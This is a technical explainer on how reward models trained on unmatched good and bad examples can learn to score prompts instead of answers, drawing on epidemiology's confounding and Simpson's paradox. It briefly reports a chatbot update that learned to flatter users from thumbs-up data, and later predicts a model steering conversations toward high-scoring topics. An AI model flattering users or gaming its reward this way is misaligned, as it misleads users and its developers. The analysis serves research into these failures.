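# Confounding by prompt in reward models trained on unmatched good and bad examples

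## What are unmatched good and bad examples, and how does a reward model learn from them?

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is for that prompt. Developers of AI assistants train reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful reply, and because a language model in training produces far more text than people could grade. They collect human judgements on some answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use it to score the rest. Fitting can introduce an error called confounding by prompt. If the good answers in the data came mostly from easy prompts or certain topics, the reward model may learn to score the prompt instead of the answer.

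Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, except that RLHF has to learn a score from people, while a game comes with its own. The reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

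Reward models are usually trained on matched pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. For example, an annotator reads two explanations of why the sky is blue and picks the better one. Unmatched examples, which many papers call unpaired, are answers labelled good or bad one at a time, so the good and bad ones need not share a prompt. A thumbs-up on a birthday poem and a thumbs-down on an answer to a tax question are two unmatched examples, and no one has compared the poem with another poem.

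### Where unmatched examples come from

Most unmatched examples come from products. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o with an extra reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, probably in part because of the thumbs data, so the company began withdrawing the update within days.

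Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. In the training set of a million replies, those with hearts were oversampled to make up 10%, and every reply without a heart counted as a negative. The hearts clustered in emotional conversation with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so a missing heart on a spreadsheet formula, for example, is weak evidence that the formula was wrong.

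Picking a cut-off turns star ratings and other scores into good and bad labels. In the simplest version, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *KTO*, examples that score above the cut-off count as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with more weight on the extreme scores.

In programming and mathematics, a machine can label the examples. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, had a model write eight candidate programs for each problem, ran the test suite on them, and kept at most one program that passed and one that failed. A problem yields a matched pair if some programs pass and others fail, only a good example if all eight pass, and only a bad one if all eight fail. For two of their three models, they also added reference solutions as good examples, so that hard problems had good examples too.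 The third model trained only on its own programs.

Labels can also come from users' replies. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. To get enough approvals, they also counted signs of engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question, as positive. This gave them 186,000 single answers, each rated on a four-step scale from rejection to satisfaction. Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues corrected some 572 labels. They then tested whether the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal of a sensitive request above the alternative. Its accuracy was 90.4% with those corrections and 28.5% without them. The corrections affected only a third of a percent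 of the data, which shows that a small set of one-sided labels can have a very large effect when they all concern the same sort of prompt.

All of this material is easier to collect than matched pairs, which need someone to produce a second answer and someone to compare the two. Even so, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course that in practice almost everyone still trains on pairs and keeps single ratings as a supplement.

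### A loss for pairs and a loss for single answers

A loss is the quantity that training makes small. For matched pairs the usual loss comes from a model of comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the better and the worse answer. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to

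$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

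A single labelled answer has no partner to subtract. The usual loss is then binary cross-entropy, which is what Han and colleagues used for their hearts. It treats $\sigma(r(x,y))$ as the predicted probability that the answer carries a good label:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)\ \text{ for a good answer},\qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)\ \text{ for a bad one}.$$

The same two answers, a good one with score 2 and a bad one with score 1, have losses of 0.13 and 1.31. Adding 3 to both scores lowers the good answer's loss to 0.01 and raises the bad answer's to 4.02, even though their order stays the same. This loss therefore depends on the level of the scores as well as their ranking, and the level has to fit the labels on every prompt in the data.

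The two formulas are closely related, because the Bradley-Terry loss is itself a binary cross-entropy, as Lambert points out. It trains the model to predict which of two answers won, while cross-entropy on single answers trains it to predict whether an answer got a good label, and that label can depend on many things besides the answer.

### The implicit reward

A separate reward model is not strictly necessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model already defines one. They started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference model's probability of an answer, the best model under that goal has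 probabilities

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. If $\beta=0.1$ and an answer is now three times as probable as under the reference model, its implicit reward is $0.1\times\log 3$, or about 0.11.

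The second term depends only on the prompt, and computing it would require summing over every possible answer. It cancels in a matched pair because it appears in both scores, but it remains when the loss uses single answers. This cancellation let Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on pairs in one step, a method known as DPO.

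### KTO

The method that made training on unmatched examples common is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. Its name refers to prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge uncertain outcomes: as gains or losses from some reference point, with losses weighing more than equal gains. KTO takes over this outline. Let $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is the implicit reward before multiplication by $\beta$. The value of an example is

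$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable},\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable},\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over the data, where $\lambda_y$ stands for $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$, both weights are 1, $z_0=2$, and an answer has $r_\theta=12$. Its distance from the reference point, times $\beta$, is 1. The loss is then $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$ if the answer is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable.

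No example can add more than its weight to the loss, whereas under binary cross-entropy the loss grows without limit as a score gets more wrong. Examples with extreme scores in either direction also have little influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partial protection against mislabelled data, but concede that it can also make the method ignore hard examples that it needs to learn from. When they replaced the bounded curve with a logarithmic one, results fell by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 11 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

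The reference point $z_0$ is the divergence of the current model from the reference model on a given prompt, which is the average $r_\theta$ of the answers the current model would itself write. It prevents a model from gaining by raising the probability of good answers through a large drift from the reference model, because that drift raises $z_0$ as well. Sampling fresh answers for every prompt is slow, so the training code estimates $z_0$ by mismatching the examples in a small batch. It combines the first prompt with the second answer, the second prompt with the third answer, and so on, wrapping around at the end. It then averages $r_\theta$ over these combinations and replaces a negative average with zero. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts KTO to language models that refine a whole text in parallel,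 simplifies this further by using the plain batch average of the scores. Either way, the code subtracts the same number from every example in the batch, whatever its prompt.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. Peng and colleagues first found seventeen negative replies for every positive one in WildChat. For a log with those proportions, $\lambda_D$ would need to be between 17 and about 25 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. The recommended range slightly favors good examples because, on most benchmarks, producing good answers mattered more than avoiding bad ones. Later summaries such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead stress that a thumbs-down should have more influence than a thumbs-up.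 The weights depend only on the label, so a thumbs-up gets the same $\lambda_D$ whether the prompt is easy or hard.

In its first tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it scored 53.5 on GSM8K against DPO's 40.0. It still performed well when each prompt kept only one of its answers. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of the training data by splitting matched pairs, so every prompt had one good and one bad example, a balance that a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't guarantee.

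Others soon applied the method to real logs and related losses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes KTO as a baseline for learning from approval and complaint in users' replies, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) considers it alongside Binary Classifier Optimization, which feeds the implicit reward into binary cross-entropy. Probably the largest deployment among these is at the phone maker OPPO, whose assistant Xiaobu has over 150 million monthly users and suggests follow-up queries. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a set of suggestions as good if the user clicks any of them and bad otherwise. They left DPO out of their comparison because collecting a good and a bad set for the same conversation was impractical. In a live test in April 2026, plain KTO raised the click-through rate from 30.95% to 31.67%, and a version with extra weights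 for user activity and for suggestions that trigger a phone function reached 31.98%. Training on unmatched examples can therefore work, but a rise in clicks does not show what the model has learned from them.

### Confounders and odds ratios

Epidemiologists have long worked with this sort of data, because they also compare cases with non-cases who differ in more than one way. "Confounder" is their term for a third factor that is tied to both the feature under study and the outcome, and that distorts the link between them.

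Imagine a survey of 2,000 people that asks whether coffee causes lung disease. Half of them smoke. Among the 1,000 smokers, 800 drink coffee, and 20% of the smokers are ill whether they drink it or not. Among the 1,000 non-smokers, 200 drink coffee, and 2% are ill, again with or without coffee. These numbers are invented, and in them coffee does nothing. Now leave out the question about smoking:

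| | Ill | Healthy | Odds of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 164 | 836 | 0.196 |
| Others | 56 | 944 | 0.059 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here, that equals the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy ones. The odds ratio is the odds with the feature divided by the odds without it, which is 0.196 / 0.059, or about 3.3. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and the ratio is exactly 1 among smokers and non-smokers taken separately. The 3.3 arises entirely because coffee drinkers in this survey are mostly smokers.

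Research on user feedback already uses odds ratios. When choosing which click to train on, Han and colleagues checked which one was associated with users returning in their second week. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with an odds ratio of 1.08 for returning, after adjustment for the number of prompts the user sent that day and other factors. Without the adjustment, these factors could confound the association, as smoking could in the coffee survey that didn't ask about it.

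For preference data, the odds are those of a good label, and the feature is a property of the answer, such as its length or a confident tone. Binary cross-entropy treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability of a good label, so the reward score $r$ is the logarithm of the odds, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of an odds ratio. A model fitted to the coffee table with coffee as its only input would score coffee drinkers about 1.2 higher than the others, since $\log 3.3\approx 1.2$, and this would be correct as a prediction for that table. In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the prompt's difficulty or topic can be a confounder, as smoking is in the coffee example. Unlike the careless survey, a reward model includes the confounder in its input, because that input contains the prompt. But its training data may contain hardly any bad answers to easy prompts and hardly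 any good answers to hard ones, so it is unclear whether the model can learn to distinguish a good answer from an answer to an easy prompt.

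## How can an easy prompt make an answer look good?

When a reward model is trained with binary cross-entropy on single answers, its score approaches the log-odds that a given answer to a given prompt is labeled good, provided the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough. A model that reached these log-odds would be the best possible classifier for the logged data. Its score can be broken into parts with Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability.

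### Two parts of one score

The good-rate of a prompt, written $P(\text{good}\mid x)$, is the chance that a logged answer to that prompt has a good label. Let $p(y\mid x,\text{good})$ be the probability of answer $y$ among the good answers to $x$, and $p(y\mid x,\text{bad})$ its probability among the bad ones. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)},\qquad P(\text{bad}\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad}\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

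Dividing one by the other removes $p(y\mid x)$, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})}{p(y\mid x,\text{bad})}+\operatorname{logit}P(\text{good}\mid x),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds.

The logarithm of the ratio compares answers to one prompt. It is positive when $y$ is more typical of the prompt's good answers than of its bad ones. The last term is a prompt offset, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. A prompt with a good-rate of 90% has an offset of 2.2, and one with a good-rate of 20% has an offset of −1.4. Two answers that are equally unremarkable for their own prompts therefore get scores 3.6 apart. This difference is correct as a prediction of the label, but it is misleading when someone reads the score as a grade for the answer.

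The offset cancels in a matched pair, just as the prompt-only term of the implicit reward does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the general point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of the comparisons unchanged, so pairs can identify differences between rewards but not their level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that such an addition also doesn't change which answer to a prompt is chosen as best.

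In pooled data the offset stays, and the loss rewards the model for learning it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show this exactly for squared error. Take $n$ answers to one prompt, with scores $r_j$, human ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j=r_j-h_j$. The average squared error is then

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The sum on the right measures mistakes in comparing the answers with each other. The squared term that follows it measures the gap between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and a model can close that gap without comparing any answers. Cross-entropy does not separate as cleanly into these two parts, but it creates the same incentive.

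A theorem seems at first to make the difference between the two kinds of data unimportant. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved that the cross-entropy of a good and a bad answer is always larger than their pair loss, so lowering it lowers a ceiling on the pair loss. With $a$ for the good answer's score and $b$ for the bad one's, the proof is one line:

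$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=1+e^{b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}>1+e^{b-a}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the cross-entropy of the two answers, and the logarithm of the right side is their pair loss. But the guarantee is for two answers to the same prompt. It extends to averages only if the good and bad examples come from the same distribution of prompts, which Jung and colleagues call a strong assumption. They note that if a chatbot writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. Lowering the cross-entropy on this feedback may teach the reward model only to score a poem above a program, which doesn't help it rank two programs.

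### Showing the steps: an invented example

In this invented example, a log holds one answer to each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard prompts. Only 20% of the easy answers show their steps, compared with 80% of the hard ones, because a question like 7 × 8 needs no derivation. Showing steps helps in both groups. On easy prompts, 90% of the answers with steps are good, compared with 80% of the answers without them. On hard prompts, the figures are 36% and 20%.

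| | With steps | Without steps | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 180 good, 20 bad | 640 good, 160 bad | 2.25 |
| Hard prompts | 288 good, 512 bad | 40 good, 160 bad | 2.25 |
| All prompts | 468 good, 532 bad | 680 good, 320 bad | 0.41 |

Showing the steps multiplies the odds of a good label by 2.25 among easy prompts and by the same factor among hard ones. In the pooled log, it appears to divide those odds by more than two. A scorer that used only this feature would score answers with steps at −0.13 and answers without them at 0.75, and a language model trained against it would learn to leave out the steps.

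A scorer that also had prompt difficulty as an input would avoid this mistake. It would score answers to easy prompts 2.20 with steps and 1.39 without, and answers to hard prompts −0.58 with steps and −1.39 without. Steps add 0.81 in both groups, which is the natural logarithm of 2.25. The offset remains, since an answer without steps to an easy prompt scores almost 2 points above an answer with steps to a hard one, but the order within each group is right.

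A real reward model reads the prompt and falls somewhere between these two scorers. Suppose it classifies difficulty correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the steps or the label. The odds ratio for steps is then 0.76 among the prompts it classifies as easy and 0.96 among those it classifies as hard, so the sign is still wrong in both groups. At 95% accuracy the ratios are 1.09 and 1.33, and even at 99% they reach only 1.83 and 1.97. This happens because the steps are themselves evidence about difficulty. At 90% accuracy, 31% of the worked answers in the group classified as easy come from hard prompts, compared with under 3% of the bare ones. The scorer gives worked answers in that group lower scores because their prompts are more likely to be hard.

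The loss provides little incentive to get the steps right. Predicting the overall good-rate of 57.4% for every answer gives a loss of 0.682 per example. Using the difficulty lowers this to 0.552, and also using the steps correctly lowers it to 0.544, so the difficulty lowers the loss about sixteen times as much as the steps do. Using the steps backwards, without the difficulty, gives 0.659. This improvement over 0.682 is almost three times as large as the one from using the steps correctly alongside the difficulty.

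### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. According to Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, Karl Pearson noticed it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but Edward Simpson's 1951 paper showed how merging tables can produce paradoxical conclusions. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* describes the paradox as an extreme form of confounding. Milder forms exaggerate an association, shrink it, or create one where none exists, as in the coffee survey.

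Reversals also occur in real logs of accepted and rejected answers. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the asker can accept one answer as the best. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) compared answers by their position in a user's session. Later answers were more likely to be accepted in the pooled data, but less likely among sessions of equal length. Every session has a first answer but only longer sessions have a third, so the pooled averages for different positions describe different sets of sessions.

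The numbers in the steps example were chosen to produce a reversal. In studies of answer length, the pooled and within-problem comparisons point in the same direction. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that a model's answers to competition mathematics grew longer as the problems got harder, and that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found the same gap in all four combinations of model and dataset it tested, and asked whether hard questions cause the length or the length causes errors. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. It generated ten answers to each of 150 problems with two small reasoning models, and dropped the problems on which all ten were right or all ten wrong. Wrong answers were still longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other, so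 the difficulty of the problems cannot fully explain the gap for those models. A scorer trained on their pooled answers would probably learn correctly that longer answers are more often wrong, but misjudge the size of the effect.

### The log as a case-control study

In a case-control study, epidemiologists start from people who have a disease (the cases), choose others who do not (the controls), and compare the two groups' past exposures. In a preference log, the label corresponds to the disease, a feature of the answer to the exposure, and the prompt's difficulty or topic to a confounder.

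The comparison also explains why the odds ratio is a good measure here. Investigators decide how many controls to recruit, which makes the share of sick people in their study arbitrary but does not affect the odds ratio. Han and colleagues similarly raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. If the extra hearts were a fair sample, this multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111 on every prompt and added 4.7 to every ideal score, leaving the differences between prompts and any confounding unchanged.

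Hajian Tilaki (2012), in *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, gives three conditions for a confounder, and difficulty meets them all in the steps example:

- It goes together with the exposure. Steps are four times as common on hard prompts.
- It affects the outcome among the exposed and the unexposed alike. Going from easy to hard lowers the good-rate from 90% to 36% with steps, and from 80% to 20% without.
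- It is not a link in the chain from exposure to outcome. The prompt comes before the answer, so showing steps cannot have made it harder.

The last condition is less clear-cut in long conversations, where the prompt includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward models gave too much weight to the satisfaction users had shown in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply. That earlier satisfaction is a confounder when judging the latest reply, but it is partly a result of the chatbot's behavior when judging the whole conversation.

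### Where the analogy strains

Smoking is one variable with a few levels, while a prompt is a text that may occur only once. No log contains a good and a bad answer to every possible prompt, let alone every combination of prompt and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that a reward model can still generalise if, among other things, a smaller set of underlying features determines the reward and the data contain all combinations of those features. They add that weaker conditions may sometimes be enough, but in practice some combinations are rare. For example, work-related prompts tend to get formal answers, and casual prompts tend to get informal ones. If casual prompts also get more thumbs-up, "people like casual topics" and "people like an informal tone" fit the log almost equally well, and telling which is true would require a great deal of data.

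They also measured how much this kind of entanglement reduces accuracy. Using a public collection of rated answers, they constructed preferences from two qualities, truthfulness and following instructions, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. They then tested the reward models on answers where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated qualities and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. All of this data consisted of matched pairs, so pairing answers to the same prompt does not by itself separate two features that nearly always occur together.

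A prompt also changes what counts as a good answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which has a higher ideal level in a summary than in creative writing. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, meaning that the size or direction of an effect depends on another factor. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* strictly distinguishes it from confounding. Its example is an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men and multiplies it by 1.5 in women. Both figures are true, so neither needs correcting.

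A reward model should therefore ignore the prompt's offset but still learn how the prompt changes the value of an answer's features. In the formula, this second effect is in the ratio, which compares good and bad answers to the same prompt. Hiding the prompt from the model would remove that information but not the confounding, since the scorer with the wrong sign saw no prompts.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that effect modification also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Steps raise the share of good answers by 10 percentage points on easy prompts and by 16 on hard ones, but the odds ratio is the same in both groups. Reward scores are log-odds, so on that scale the example has confounding but no effect modification.

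*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared reasoning models' longer and shorter answers to the same questions. Length made little difference on easy questions, where accuracy was high at every length, or on the hardest, where it was low at every length. On questions the model could solve some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also held the question fixed and found that shorter reasoning with less reviewing generally went with higher accuracy, especially on harder mathematics. On easier questions, some models did better with longer reasoning and more reviewing. A single length penalty would therefore be wrong for some of these prompts, even if it came from unconfounded data.

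### When the confounding does harm

A feature gets the wrong value only if good-rates differ between prompts, the feature is more common on some prompts than on others, and the model imperfectly separates the prompt's influence from the feature's. In the steps example, if easy and hard prompts had the same good-rate, the offset would be one constant for the whole log. If half of the answers in each group showed their steps, the pooled odds ratio would be 1.70. This is below 2.25 because odds ratios shrink when groups with different good-rates are merged, but it is still above 1, so the feature's value would have the right sign. If the model identified difficulty perfectly, it would rank the answers to each prompt correctly, and only the offset would remain, which is harmless in some uses.

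Difficulty and topic can both meet these conditions, but in different ways.

A prompt's difficulty depends on both its wording and the model that answered it. A reward model has to estimate that difficulty, and it can use features of the answer, among other clues. The scorer that was right 90% of the time was in this situation.

The closest measurements come from hallucination detectors, which are classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong. They too learn from pooled right and wrong answers. They are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 50%. In the steps example, a scorer that used only difficulty would reach a pooled AUROC of 75%, but 50% within each prompt.

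Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, reported both pooled and within-question scores for real detectors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a detector called HARP scored 77.5% pooled and 67.8% within questions when applied to a Qwen model. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the same detector scored 79.9% pooled and 82.7% within questions. The effect of the questions on a pooled score therefore varies with the data. The comparison is rough because the pooled figure includes questions on which all ten answers were wrong, and the within-question figure has to leave them out.

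*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similarly mixed result. Features of the question predicted much of what its correctness probe predicted, but the probe also ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of comparisons. In a second set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer committed to a result earlier than the right one, and 52% of the time otherwise, so it was probably relying on timing even with the question held fixed.

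**Topic.** A reward model can usually recognise a topic from a few words. The larger problems are the lack of overlap, as with formal and informal tone, and labels that differ between topics for reasons unrelated to the answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) examines predictors that judge, before a model has answered, whether it will be right. In one dataset, the share of correct answers from a LLaMA model was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so recognising the area was nearly enough to predict whether the model would be right. Some of the differences came from the labels. For instance, the answer key listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers counted as wrong.

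How much user ratings differ by topic depends on the product. In 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for household tasks, *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found an average of 4.01 out of 5 for recipes and a lower average for DIY. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports averages between 2.42 and 2.77 for six kinds of task, from troubleshooting to brainstorming. Those figures imply that the kind of task accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. This is good evidence that a reward model could not predict these ratings well from the six categories alone, but it might still predict them from the difficulty of the prompt, which can vary just as much within each category.

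*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) shows how such a grouping can distort pooled correlations, though its texts are grouped by language rather than topic. The study tested whether statistics of a model's activations on texts in African languages could predict where extra computation would help. One statistic, angular dispersion, had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the benefit, which fell to 0.061 after controlling for language. Another, effective rank, went from −0.009 to −0.127. Choosing between them by pooled correlation would have favored angular dispersion, even though effective rank had the stronger correlation after controlling for language.

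The most direct report from a deployed chatbot comes from Meta, where Nie and colleagues trained classifiers with cross-entropy to predict thumbs-up and other reactions. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so they concluded that a reward model could take a shortcut by detecting the use instead of assessing the reply. They don't report how much of the score this explained, and they list other biases too, such as users giving a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye. Because of these biases, and because an earlier release had overfitted its reward model, they kept the thumbs-up model out of reinforcement learning. They used it only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies to the same prompt, where the offset due to the prompt cancels.

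## When does a prompt-level error change what a model learns to do?

Meta could still use its thumbs-up model to rank replies to the same prompt, where the offset cancels. Confounding by prompt therefore does no harm in some uses of a reward model, because the offset always cancels in them.

### Uses in which the offset cancels

Adding any function of the prompt alone, $c(x)$, to the reward doesn't change the order of the answers to each prompt. Best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, therefore keeps the same answer. Pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the better answer scores higher, also stays the same.

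Reinforcement learning is less obvious, because it uses the size of the reward as well as the order. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward adds $c(x)\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)$ to this quantity, which equals $c(x)$ because probabilities sum to one. Every candidate model gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In the formula for the best model, the offset multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by the same factor:

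$$\frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,Z(x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between answers and the same best model.

In the steps example, the odds of a good label on easy prompts were 9 with steps and 4 without. On hard prompts, they were 0.5625 and 0.25. If the reward is the log-odds, $\beta=1$, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, the best model shows its steps with probability 9/13 on easy prompts and 0.5625/0.8125 on hard ones. Both are about 69%, even though the rewards are about 2.8 higher on easy prompts.

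The proof depends on the model's replies not affecting which prompts it receives. In a long conversation they do affect them, since each reply influences what the user writes next. If training adds up the scores of several replies, a model could raise its total score by steering the user towards topics with high offsets. This is a prediction from the objective, not an observation.

The offset can also make training harder without changing its goal. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 10.3 and 9.7. Plain reinforcement learning strongly raises the probability of either answer when it samples it, and the small difference between the two emerges only after many samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that this noise can make learning unstable. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to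 each prompt and subtracts their mean reward. Both each reward and the mean include $c(x)$, so the subtraction removes it exactly.

All of this assumes that the model trains on answers it has just written. The average push that the offset gives to the model's parameters is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0.$$

Logged answers usually come from an older model with different probabilities $\mu(y\mid x)$. The sum is generally not zero when $\mu$ replaces the first $\pi$. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about training on single rated answers. A wrong constant for a prompt only adds noise when the answers are sampled from the current model, but it biases the result when they come from a log, as most unmatched examples do.

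### Features that take on the offset

The proofs assume a reward that is correct except for the prompt-level offset $c(x)$. A trained reward model may not fully separate this offset from the correct reward, so part of the offset can end up in the weights the model gives to features of the answer.

For a linear scorer, the size of this error has an exact formula. Suppose the true log-odds are $c(x)+w f(x,y)$, where $f$ is a feature of the answer, such as showing the steps. The scorer fits these log-odds by least squares, using $f$ and some imperfect measure of the prompt. Its weight on the feature is then

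$$\hat w = w+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde f,c)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde f)},$$

where $\tilde f$ is what remains of the feature after the measure of the prompt has predicted as much of it as it can. The extra term vanishes if the measure captures $c$ completely, or if the rest of the feature is unrelated to $c$. In the steps example, a scorer with no measure of the prompt has an extra term of −1.66, which turns the correct weight of 0.81 into −0.85.

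This error changes how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so it affects best-of-n sampling, pairwise accuracy and reinforcement learning. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward doesn't help, because the wrong weight still applies to the differences between answers.

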